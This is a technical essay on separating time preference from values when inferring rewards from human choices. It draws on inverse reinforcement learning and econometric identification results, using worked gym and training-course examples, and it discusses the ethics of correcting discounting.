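# Separating Time Preference from Values When Learning Rewards from Human Behavior

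## The problem and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning uses machine learning to infer what people value from what they do. Economists pursue the same aim with dynamic discrete choice models, which describe a person who repeatedly picks from a few options, looks ahead, and is subject to random shifts in taste. Both express the person's values as a reward function (economists say utility or payoff), which assigns a number to each action in each situation for what it is worth to the person at the moment it occurs. Both also need a discount function, which gives the weight the person places on rewards at each delay. When an action has delayed consequences, behavior depends on both the rewards and their weights, so a small reward with a large weight can produce the same behavior as a large reward with a small weight.

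Someone who skips exercise in most months may care little about good health, or may care a great deal but find the benefit too distant to outweigh an unpleasant hour today. A log of gym visits is consistent with either explanation.

The ambiguity matters when a program has to learn a person's preferences, but not when it only has to imitate the person. For imitation, any reward function that reproduces the behavior will do, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what the person values. In one of their simulations, an agent eats at a donut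 store on two outings and at a vegetarian cafe on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. Their own model, which allows for a strong pull toward whatever is close at hand, puts probability 0.59 on a preference for the cafe. The assumption about discounting is enough to reverse the conclusion, although 0.59 is not much above one half and depends on how much random error the analyst expects beforehand.

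Developers are already building assistants that depend on such inferences. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes a prototype that infers long-term goals from everyday computer use. A baseline system suggested comparing products or bookmarking some features for later, while the prototype proposed reserving 30 minutes to finish an evaluation that served one of the user's goals. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a benchmark of scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, and both are labeled. An assistant with real users has no such labels, so it has to infer from behavior which is the goal and which is the preference.

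### A choice with numbers

Suppose the person decides once, this month, whether to exercise or skip. Exercising is unpleasant and has a reward of −2, while skipping has a reward of 0. Next month the person will be in one of two states, fit or unfit. The transition probabilities give the chance of each state after each choice. The chance of being fit is 0.8 after exercising and 0.3 after skipping. Being fit has a reward of H next month and being unfit has a reward of 0, and the example ends after that month. The discount factor δ is the weight on a reward one period away relative to the same reward now.

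Let H be 4 and δ be 0.9. The total value of an action, usually written Q, is its present reward plus its continuation value, meaning the discounted value the person expects from all later periods:

Q(exercise) = −2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.88

Q(skip) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.08

Someone who simply took the larger number would never exercise. Real people vary from month to month, so the model adds a taste shock to each option: it rains, or a friend suggests a run. The person sees the shocks and the analyst does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve, also called the Gumbel distribution), the probability of each choice has a simple form, known as logit in economics and softmax in machine learning:

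P(exercise) = exp(0.88) / [exp(0.88) + exp(1.08)] = 0.45

Taking logarithms gives the equation on which most of the subject rests. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, both start their analysis of what choices reveal from it. The log odds, the logarithm of how often the person takes one option divided by how often they take the other, equal the difference between the two values:

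log odds of exercising = Q(exercise) − Q(skip) = −2 + δ × (0.8 − 0.3) × H = −0.20

A second person, with H = 8 and δ = 0.45, values health twice as much but discounts it twice as heavily, so the log odds are again −0.20. The two people's choice probabilities differ only when the timing changes. The table shows how likely each is to exercise.

| When the health benefit arrives | H = 4, δ = 0.9 | H = 8, δ = 0.45 |
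|---|---|---|
| One month later (the observed choice) | 45% | 45% |
| In the same month | 50% | 88% |
| Two months later | 41% | 23% |

If an assistant mistook the second person for the first, it would have little reason to look for a form of exercise with immediate benefits, even though such an option would nearly double how often the second person exercises.

The log odds depend only on differences between Q values, so the example could set the reward for skipping to 0. Analysts call such an option the reference action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that fixing its reward in every state is a common way to get a unique answer, and that zero may be reasonable for an outside option. Fixing the reward is still an assumption, and Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value can fit the observed choices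 perfectly and still give wrong predictions about a changed environment. The scale of the shocks, σ, is also set by convention. The log odds equal the difference in Q divided by σ, so setting σ to 1 means measuring rewards in units of noise.

When the decision repeats, the value of arriving in a state has to include the choices the person will make there. Before the shocks are known, facing the choice above is worth

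V = log[exp(0.88) + exp(1.08)] = 1.68

This exceeds 1.08, the better of the two Q values, since the person can exercise in exactly those months when the shocks favor it. For a problem without an end date, the model consists of this formula for V in every state s together with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (average of V over next month's states, given s and action a)

where r is the reward function. The pair is known as the soft Bellman equation, and it has exactly one solution when δ is below 1. V now depends on every reward and on δ at once. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, locate the basic difficulty here: Q combines immediate reward with preferences over future states, and behavior shows only Q differences. (Symbols vary between papers. Rawat and Rust write β for δ, as do Abbring and Daljord; Cao and colleagues write γ.)

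### Three ways to discount

So far, each further month of delay has multiplied the weight by the same δ, which is called exponential discounting. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson et al., 2016) compares it with hyperbolic discounting, where the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens, and with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the weight of everything that is not immediate by an extra factor β below one, called the present bias. The table gives the weights under the paper's illustrative parameters and adds the simpler hyperbola common in machine learning.

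| Discount function (delay t) | Parameters | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ^t | δ = 0.944 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.562 |
| Hyperbolic, (1 + αt)^(−γ/α) | α = 4, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.669 | 0.577 | 0.395 |
| Simple hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt) | k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, 1 and then βδ^t | β = 0.7, δ = 0.957 | 1 | 0.670 | 0.641 | 0.451 |

For the exponential person, the weight on a reward falls by 5.6 percent with each period of delay. For the quasi-hyperbolic person, it falls by a third in the first period and by 4.3 percent in each later one. For the first hyperbola, the drop shrinks gradually, from 33 percent in the first period to 14 in the second and about 2.5 by the tenth. Someone who observed only choices between rewards now and rewards next month could hardly tell the first hyperbola from the quasi-hyperbolic curve, because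 their weights at a delay of one period differ by only about 0.001.

The shape of the discount function affects whether a person sticks to a plan. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise in the next period (−16), and enjoy the benefit in the period after that (30). With weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One period later, exercising is immediate and the benefit is one period away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the agent doesn't do it, even though its rewards haven't changed. Among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only the exponential rules out such reversals. With any other, a person's behavior also depends on foresight. Economists call people naive if they fail to foresee their own present bias and sophisticated if they plan around it.

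A discount function is meant to describe only time preference. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, insist on separating time preference from other influences on choices over time. One of these is the risk that a promised reward never arrives, which Cohen and colleagues treat as a possible confound.

### One choice equation in two literatures

Each field adds a behavioral model, the assumed rule that turns a person's rewards and discounting into choices, but the source of variation in choices differs between the two. In the econometric model, the person always takes the best option, and choices vary because of taste shocks that the analyst cannot see. In entropy-regularized (or maximum entropy) inverse reinforcement learning, the person picks probabilities for the options and receives a bonus for spreading them out, and there are no taste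 shocks. The bonus is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 for a certain choice and 0.693 for a fair coin toss between two options.

In the second story, the person deciding whether to exercise chooses p, the probability of exercising, to maximize 0.88p + 1.08(1 − p) plus the entropy. The best p is 0.45, the same as the logit answer. At that p, the average Q is 0.990 and the entropy is 0.688, which add up to 1.678, the V computed earlier. In the econometric story, 0.688 is the average shock attached to the option the person chooses.

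*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the match is general. If independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale one are added to a set of Q values, the expected value of the largest total is log Σ exp(Q), and each option has the largest total with its softmax probability. When a person instead maximizes average Q plus entropy with weight one, the first-order condition makes each probability proportional to exp(Q), and the maximum is again log Σ exp(Q). Both models therefore lead to the same soft Bellman equation, which has a unique solution, so they give the same choice probabilities. Shocks with a different mean shift all the Q values by a constant and don't change behavior.

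Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and the econometric explanation is more plausible as psychology. The difference doesn't affect inference, because nobody can distinguish the two explanations from records of states and actions. A theorem about which rewards and discount factors fit a given set of choice probabilities therefore applies in both fields.

The transfer is limited because much work in inverse reinforcement learning uses a related rule called Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax rule to Q values computed as if the person would choose perfectly from then on. Under this rule, next month's exercise decision would count as 1.08 instead of 1.68. Skalse and Abate use this version, and so does the early Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust discuss, so a result proved for one rule needs checking before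 anyone applies it to the other. Kang's theorem also assumes exponential discounting.

### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identified if we could determine it from unlimited data of a given kind, meaning enough to know the whole population from which the data come (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). It is point identified if only one value fits. It is set identified, or partially identified, if the data and assumptions rule out some of the logically possible values but leave more than one (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Lewbel gives the example of household budgets. If data show that households spend an average of 30 percent of their budgets on food, the average share spent on clothing, which nobody recorded, must lie between 0 and 70 percent.

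The same is true of the exercise log. Suppose the analyst already knows the cost of exercising and the transition probabilities. With unlimited observations of identical decisions, the analyst can determine that the log odds are −0.20, and hence that the product δH is 3.6. Since δ is at most 1, H must be at least 3.6, but the analyst can't narrow H down further. Nor can the analyst narrow down δ, because every δ between 0 and 1 can be paired with an H that gives the same product. Full-scale models have the same problem, because without restrictions on the reward function, one person's choices in one setting are compatible with any discount factor. Abbring and Daljord observe that researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at some plausible value, such as 0.95. Here, setting δ to 0.95 would give H = 3.79 for both people, which is close to the true value for the first but less than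 half the true value for the second.

More data would make the estimate of the product δH more precise, but it would not separate δ from H. With 100 recorded decisions, a 95 percent confidence interval for δH runs from about 2.8 to 4.4. With 10,000, it runs from about 3.5 to 3.7. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A general theory of identification* (2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished problems that come from "the variability of finite samples" from limits that persist with infinitely many observations. Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat estimating how often the person takes each action as mostly a matter of counting, and recovering the reward from those frequencies as a different problem that counting does not solve.

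Even when a quantity is identified, its estimate can be useless. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It uses exclusion restrictions, which assume that some factor changes future prospects but not the present reward. Two such restrictions usually identify β and δ. In samples of realistic size, though, the data give a good estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of each factor, because the two enter the equations almost interchangeably. The weights tabulated earlier show why. Changing β from 0.7 to 0.75 and δ from 0.957 to 0.893 leaves the weight at a delay of one period at 0.670 and moves the weight at two periods only from 0.641 to 0.598. Separating present bias from ordinary discounting depends on detecting differences of about that size.

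## Deciding what counts as a value and what counts as discounting

The exercise example treated δ as reflecting only a person's attitude to time. But people can have other reasons to care less about a delayed reward, and Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for all such reasons, including time preference. Anyone separating values from time preference has to decide which of these reasons to count as values and which as time preference. They also have to decide how to treat the remaining time preference, because some writers think an adviser should respect it and others think it is a mistake.

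We will call the two people from the exercise example Ann (H = 4, δ = 0.9) and Ben (H = 8, δ = 0.45). Both exercise in 45 percent of months.

### Where each source of impatience belongs

A model of choice can represent a reason to be impatient in the reward function, the person's beliefs about what will happen, the constraints on what they can do, or the discount function.

| What drives the choice | Where it belongs |
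|---|---|
| Pure time preference: an experience counts for less because it comes later | Discount function (δ) |
| Present bias: immediate experiences get extra weight | Discount function (β) |
| Doubt that the later reward will arrive | Beliefs |
| Lack of cash or credit | Constraints |
| Diminishing value of larger amounts | Reward function |
| Pleasure or dread in anticipation | Reward function, in the period of waiting |
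| Expected changes in taste | Reward function if the forecast is right; any error in the forecast belongs in beliefs |

Doubt about whether exercise works is easy to mistake for discounting. Cara values fitness as much as Ben does (H = 8) and discounts as little as Ann (δ = 0.9), but she thinks exercise raises her chance of being fit from 0.3 to only 0.55, when the true figure is 0.8. Her log odds of exercising are −2 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 8 = −0.20, so she too exercises in 45 percent of months. If she learned the true figure, she would exercise in 83 percent. The same information would not change how often Ann or Ben exercises, because they already have it.

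Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can also produce the same weights as discounting. Suppose someone with δ = 0.95 thinks a promised reward has a 10 percent chance of falling through in each month of waiting. The weight on a reward t months away is then (0.9 × 0.95)^t, the same as for someone with δ = 0.855 who is certain the reward will come. If the person instead thinks any delayed reward has a 30 percent chance of never coming, however long the delay, the weights are 1, 0.7δ, 0.7δ² and so on, the same as for a present-biased person with β = 0.7.

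An experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Frederick and colleagues describe, suggests that certainty strongly affects how people choose between earlier and later payments. When respondents chose between 100 florins immediately and 110 in a month, 82 percent took the immediate payment. In another group, where each payment had only a 50 percent chance of arriving, 39 percent chose the immediate one. Halving both chances should not change the ranking for someone who weights each outcome by its probability, so time preference alone cannot explain the drop.

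Money causes a different problem, because people can borrow and save it. Even if δ is 1, someone who pays 60 percent a year on a debt does better to take $100 today than $150 in a year, since the $100 saves $160 in repayments. Someone who can borrow and save freely at one interest rate should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, whatever their time preference. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, conclude that discounting applies to the timing of utility, not the timing of payments, and note that newer experiments ask people when they would rather do unpleasant work. Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of air conditioner purchases fits the idea that credit matters. The implied discount rate was 39 percent for households with incomes under $10,000 and 8.9 percent for those earning $25,000 to $35,000. But Frederick and colleagues point out that a shortage of credit does not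 explain why a person with thousands of dollars in a savings account would prefer $100 today to $150 next year.

Even without borrowing or uncertainty, a choice between money now and money later depends on both discounting and how much the person values extra money. If $100 this year is as good as $200 next year, the discount rate in dollars is 100 percent. But if utility grows with the square root of the amount, $200 is worth only 1.41 times as much as $100, so the discount rate on utility is 41 percent. Someone who expects to be richer next year also has reason to take the money now, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. The reward function should capture both the declining value of extra money and the effect of expected wealth.

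Anticipation can make a person look more patient than they are. Suppose an injection has a reward of −10, and a month of dreading it has a reward of −1 now. With a monthly discount factor of δ = 0.95, having the injection today is worth −10 and waiting a month is worth −1 − 9.5 = −10.5, so the person has it today. An analyst who left out the dread would conclude that δ is above 1. Pleasant anticipation has a similar effect when someone puts off a treat to look forward to it.

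Tastes also change, and people foresee the changes with varying accuracy. A person who expects to enjoy climbing less at 70 has a reason to climb sooner, even without any time preference, so the reward function should depend on age. A hungry shopper who buys as though the hunger will last is making a forecasting error called projection bias, which the model should represent in the shopper's beliefs. O'Donoghue and Rabin think researchers have sometimes confused present bias with projection bias, habit, anticipation, or the pleasure of good news and the pain of bad news.

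The hardest case to classify is an immediate temptation, such as the smell of food. Frederick and colleagues suggest asking whether it changes how much the person enjoys the food or only how much they want it. The effect belongs in the reward function if the person enjoys the food more and with time preference if they only want it more, but the choice to eat looks the same in both cases.

Several of these influences can act at once. In a 1989 study by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, respondents imagined arriving to collect money they had earned and hearing that a "financially solid" institute was "temporarily short of funds". They then said how much they would need to be paid later for the delay to leave them equally well off. The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, could have earned interest on an earlier payment, and had some reason to doubt that the institute would pay. Their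 answers implied discount rates of 9 to 60 percent a year, and Frederick and colleagues think that correcting for everything else might leave no pure time preference.

### Whether time preference deserves respect

On one view, any time preference that remains is part of what the person wants, so an adviser should respect it like any other preference. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* distinguishes two versions of this view. It attributes to social scientists the position that caring less about the more distant future is rational only if it is dynamically consistent, meaning that the person's plans do not reverse merely because time has passed. Permissivists think it can be rational even when plans do reverse.

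Philosophers known as temporal neutralists think both versions are wrong. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) held it self-evident "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He ruled out only preferences based on time itself. He allowed that a person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if the person will have more means or capacity for happiness then. Those exceptions correspond to the beliefs and reward function in the table above.

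Parfit (1984) called this preference the bias towards the near. The blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) describes his character Proximus, who would wholeheartedly choose intense pain later over mild pain now. Proximus is a serious problem for anyone who wants to respect every time preference. They can answer that he has no doubts about his choice, and that an adviser who overruled him would be imposing a different view of his life on him. A neutralist can reply that Proximus will also be the one in pain later, when he can no longer change the decision.

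Neutralism also has a difficulty, which Parfit raised by comparing near bias with the preference for having pain in the past. Most people are relieved when a painful experience is over, and few think this irrational. But if timing alone can never matter, it is hard to see why past pain should matter less than future pain. According to *The rationality of near bias toward both future and past events*, the traditional view is that near bias is irrational but preferring pain to be in the past is acceptable, while neutralists answer that consistency requires giving up both. Neutralists must therefore call a nearly universal feeling irrational.

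The case against discounting is easier to make when the people affected later are not the ones deciding. In a 1928 article on how much a nation should save, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey rejected discounting later enjoyments on ethical grounds, although he had earlier defended caring less about the distant future in a talk to friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the article concerned a public one. If so, the article gives little support for an assistant removing a user's discounting from decisions about that user's own life.

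A third position accepts ordinary discounting but treats present bias as an error. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrated this bias in 1999 with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 many would put the work off. They propose judging welfare by the person's long-run preferences, which means keeping δ and setting β to 1, though they acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion for doing so.

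Giving the February preference more weight than the April one needs a justification. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that someone could equally say that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that their criterion often gives the same answer as one that considers the person's preferences at every date, but this helps only where the two criteria agree. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences* argues that anyone who accepts near bias as rational should also accept dynamically inconsistent near bias. If that is right, an adviser has no good reason to remove β while leaving δ alone.

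Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, no matter when the decision is made. When the person's choices conflict, their criterion leaves the options unranked. Thoma (2020) defends this framework against the economist Robert Sugden, who objects that behavioral welfare economics usually assumes hidden "true" preferences belonging to an inner rational agent. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can work without this assumption.

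A drawback of the criterion is that it can leave many pairs of options unranked. Take a sophisticated person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957, and compare a reward of 10 next month with a larger reward ten months after that. On the long-run criterion, the later reward is better if it is above 15.5. A theorem in Bernheim and Rangel's paper implies that, if every possible way of making the decision counts, the later reward is better only if it is above about 550. The threshold is this high because some decisions unfold in steps, with a new temptation each month, and a person who foresees giving in to one of them may take the 10. Each month of waiting then multiplies the value of the later reward by βδ = 0.67, instead of by 0.957 as on the long-run criterion.

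Bernheim and Rangel respond that analysts can exclude some choices if they give reasons. Excluding decisions made in steps shrinks the unranked range in this example to rewards between 15.5 and about 22. In that range, the person would choose the later reward if deciding a month ahead and the 10 if deciding on the day. The original disagreement about which moment to trust remains.

### Three uses of a learned reward

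How much an analyst has to separate values from discounting depends on the purpose. Like imitation, predicting how often Ann and Ben will exercise next year if nothing changes requires no separation.

Predicting behavior in changed circumstances requires separating discounting from values only for some changes. Suppose a better exercise program raises the chance of being fit after exercising from 0.8 to 0.9. The log odds of exercising become −2 + 0.6 × δH, and δH is 3.6 for both Ann and Ben, so both would exercise in 54 percent of months. Knowing the product δH is enough for this prediction, but not if the timing of the health benefit changes, which is where Ann and Ben differed in the earlier example. Predicting how Cara would respond to accurate information requires separating her beliefs from both her rewards and her discounting.

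The third use is acting on a person's behalf with their discounting altered or removed. Another person, Dan, is present-biased, with H = 5.37, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.957. He also exercises in 45 percent of months, because βδH is 3.6. The table shows the value of exercising minus the value of skipping, excluding taste shocks. A positive number means the assistant should favor exercise.

| How the assistant weights next month | Ann | Ben | Dan |
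|---|---|---|---|
| As the person does when choosing | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| With present bias removed | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| With all discounting removed | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

An assistant that respects the person's current weights can treat all three people alike in this decision. One that follows O'Donoghue and Rabin has to distinguish Dan from Ben, which requires separating β from δ. One that follows Sidgwick needs to know H. Assuming the conventional δ of 0.95 gives H = 3.79 for all three. An assistant that then removes the discounting computes −2 + 0.5 × 3.79 = −0.11, so it would wrongly favor skipping for Ben, whose true figure is 2.00.

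Better data could show which of the three people the assistant is dealing with, but not which row of the table it should use. Dan would skip exercise if he chose today and would commit to exercising if he chose a month ahead. Bernheim and Rangel write of such cases, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Asking Dan which of his choices to respect doesn't settle this, because he would have to answer before the moment of temptation, and his answer would be another choice made in advance.

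Other evidence can help when it shows that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Nobody would infer that these visitors don't care whether a car hits them. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, which makes choices in the presence of those cues a poor guide to welfare. Cara's mistaken belief about exercise is likewise a reason to give her choices less weight. But Dan understands the downsides and benefits of exercise, so an assistant needs an ethical argument to overrule his choice on the day.

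## Why one person's choices in one setting cannot separate the two

Even after deciding what counts as discounting, an analyst cannot measure it from one person's choices in one setting, however long the record. In Ann and Ben's case, the analyst knew the immediate downside of exercising but not the value of being fit. The same problem arises when the analyst can work out the future benefit but has to infer the immediate reward.

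### Two people who invest equally often

Erin and Felix each decide this year whether to invest in a training course. Next year, the final year in the example, they choose between a skilled job and their current job. If these two years were repeated many times, the analyst would know exactly how often each of them takes each option. Both invest 38 percent of the time, so the log odds of investing are about −0.5. Both stay in their current job 10 percent of the time if they took the course and 74 percent if they didn't.

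The current job is the reference action, with a reward of 0 in both years. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing it next year is exp(0)/exp(V), where V is the value of reaching next year and depends on whether the person has taken the course. V is therefore −log 0.10 = 2.30 with the course and −log 0.74 = 0.30 without it, so investing raises next year's value by 2. The immediate reward of investing, r, must satisfy r + 2δ = −0.5.

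| | Erin | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor δ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Immediate reward of investing | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Future benefit after discounting | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Log odds of investing | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of investing without discounting | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Felix dislikes the course more than Erin does but discounts its benefit less. An adviser who wanted to correct for their discounting should recommend the course to Erin and not to Felix, but their behavior doesn't show which of them discounts more.

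Any other δ would fit equally well, and the advice changes at δ = 0.75. At δ = 0, the immediate reward is −0.5 and the person doesn't look ahead. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) credits the economist Charles Manski with the general version of this point. For any model of a person who looks ahead, there is a model of a person who considers only the present and makes the same choices. So the analyst can't tell whether Erin and Felix care about next year at all.

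### The construction for any choice data

The result does not depend on these numbers. Take any choice probabilities, any transition probabilities and any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, and fix the reward of the reference action in every state. Exactly one reward function then reproduces the choices. Abbring and Daljord trace this theorem to Lemma 3.3 of a 1994 chapter by John Rust and to Proposition 2 of Magnac and Thesmar's paper. Magnac and Thesmar prove it for two periods by constructing the rewards, much as in the example above. For a problem with no end date, Abbring and Daljord's version has four steps:

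1. In each state s, the softmax rule implies V(s) = Q(s, reference) − log P(reference | s). The data supply the last term.
2. The reference action has a reward of 0, so Q(s, reference) is δ times the average of V over the states that may follow it. Substituting step 1 for V leaves one linear equation per state, in which the only unknowns are the Q values of the reference action. Because δ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution.
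3. For every other action a, Q(s, a) is Q(s, reference) plus the log odds of choosing a over the reference action.
4. The reward r(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus δ times the average of V over the states that may follow a.

Each step has only one possible result, so the data and a given δ determine a single reward function. The steps work for any data and any δ. As Abbring and Daljord put it, the unrestricted model has no empirical content, because it can fit any choices.

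Suppose researchers report that a model with δ = 0.95 fits their data well. If they left the reward function unrestricted, the good fit is no evidence about δ, since 0.3 would fit exactly as well with different rewards. If 0.3 fits worse, they must have restricted the rewards, perhaps by making them a linear function of a few variables, and their estimate of δ is only as reliable as that restriction. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that researchers who fix δ in advance usually choose a value between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

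The theorem holds even though Magnac and Thesmar assume that people know the true transition probabilities, which rules out mistaken beliefs like Cara's, and that the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks. In practice the analyst usually doesn't know whether people's beliefs are accurate or how the taste shocks are distributed, so even more explanations fit the same choices.

### The reward level in each state

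Suppose an experiment had revealed δ. The analyst still could not recover the rewards without the assumption about the reference action. Cao and colleagues prove this for entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning in their Theorem 1. Fix δ and the observed choice probabilities, and choose any value function V, meaning any list of numbers for what it is worth to be in each state. With the noise scale set to 1, exactly one reward function then produces both the choices and that V:

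r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − δ × (average of V over next period's states, given s and a)

The formula comes from rearranging the softmax rule, in which log P(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Cao and colleagues also show that a person with these rewards would have the value function that the analyst picked. They prove that the largest gap between the picked and actual value functions is at most δ times itself. Since δ is below 1, the gap must be zero.

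Suppose the exercise decision repeats every month forever, and the analyst knows that δ is 0.9. As before, exercising gives a 0.8 chance of being fit next month and skipping gives 0.3. The person exercises in 45 percent of unfit months and 60 percent of fit months. The four reward functions in the table, each derived from a different value function, all produce exactly this behavior.

| Chosen V (unfit, fit) | Exercise when unfit | Skip when unfit | Exercise when fit | Skip when fit |
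|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0, 4 | −3.68 | −1.68 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 0, −4 | 2.08 | 0.48 | −1.63 | −3.84 |
| 6.84, 7.16 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

With V = (0, 4), the person dislikes exercise but puts up with it to be fit, while with V = (0, −4), the person loves exercise and dislikes being fit. The person would want a treatment that made people fit without effort in the first case, but would not want it in the second. An economist would get the last row by setting the reward for skipping to 0 in both states. This assumes that someone who skips the gym enjoys the month no more when fit.

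The row with V = (0, 0) describes a person for whom next month's state makes no difference. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume people are like this, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

### Potential shaping

The reward functions in the table differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds δΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward in every period.

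Let Φ be 4 for being fit and 0 for being unfit. The person then receives an extra 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in any month that leads to being fit, and loses 4 in any month that begins fit. Someone who becomes fit gains 3.6 now and loses 4 a month later. At δ = 0.9, the later loss counts as 3.6 now, so the two cancel and behavior does not change. On average, the change adds 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 to exercising when unfit, which turns the −3.68 in the table into −0.80.

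The cancellation depends on δ. For someone with δ = 0.5, the loss of 4 next month counts as only 2 now. Becoming fit would bring a net gain of 1.6, so the person would exercise more. Two reward functions that are interchangeable at one discount factor can therefore lead to different behavior at another.

In Cao and colleagues' model, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left once δ and the transition probabilities are known. Noise in the person's choices helps limit the ambiguity, because the analyst can infer from choice frequencies how much better one option is than another. If a person always takes the best option, the analyst learns only that no other option is better. A reward function that gives every action the same reward then fits any behavior, since all options tie.

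### Two separate gaps

Counting unknowns gives the same result. The monthly exercise problem has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to find, plus δ. The data supply two numbers, the frequency of exercise in each state. That leaves the analyst three numbers short. With n states and k actions, there are nk + 1 unknowns and n(k − 1) independent frequencies, so the shortfall is n + 1. Hao and colleagues reach the same total from the full set of model equations. One of the missing numbers is δ and the other n are reward levels, one for each state. (Part of this shortfall is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice.)

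Information that fills one gap may not fill the other. Suppose the course would make Erin and Felix's current job less enjoyable. Staying in it next year then has a reward of −1.5 for someone who took the course and still 0 for someone who didn't. Their choices next year are the same as before, so the value of reaching that year after the course is −1.5 + 2.30 = 0.80. Investing now raises next year's value by 0.5 instead of 2. The table shows the value of investing without discounting.

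| Reward of the current job after the course | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.30 |
| −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

If the analyst learned that Erin's δ is 0.5, the analyst would still not know whether she should take the course. Learning that the current job has a reward of 0 either way would also not settle the question for someone whose δ is unknown.

Magnac and Thesmar work out what the choices determine once δ is fixed but next year's reward for the reference action is not. In this example, the choices determine the value of investing and then staying in the current job, compared with staying in it both years. At δ = 0.5, this value is −1.5 in both rows. In the upper row, the course has a reward of −1.5 and the job adds nothing. In the lower row, the course has a reward of −0.75 and the less enjoyable job adds 0.5 × −1.5 = −0.75. The analyst can determine the total but not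 how it divides between the two years. Abbring and Daljord therefore treat the reward of the reference action as an important problem, but a separate one from finding δ.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether simplicity would help a program that has a full description of what a person does in every situation, but not of how the person decides. Their problem is harder than the one above because the behavioral model is also unknown, so an explanation consists of both a reward function and a decision procedure that turns rewards into behavior. They first show that every reward function fits every pattern of behavior, given a suitable procedure. An assistant that makes no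 assumption about the procedure can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Consider someone who always skips exercise. Three odd explanations fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the procedure is simply to skip.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for skipping and 0 for exercising, and takes whatever has the highest reward right now.
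- The person gets a reward of −1 for skipping and 0 for exercising, and takes whatever has the lowest reward right now.

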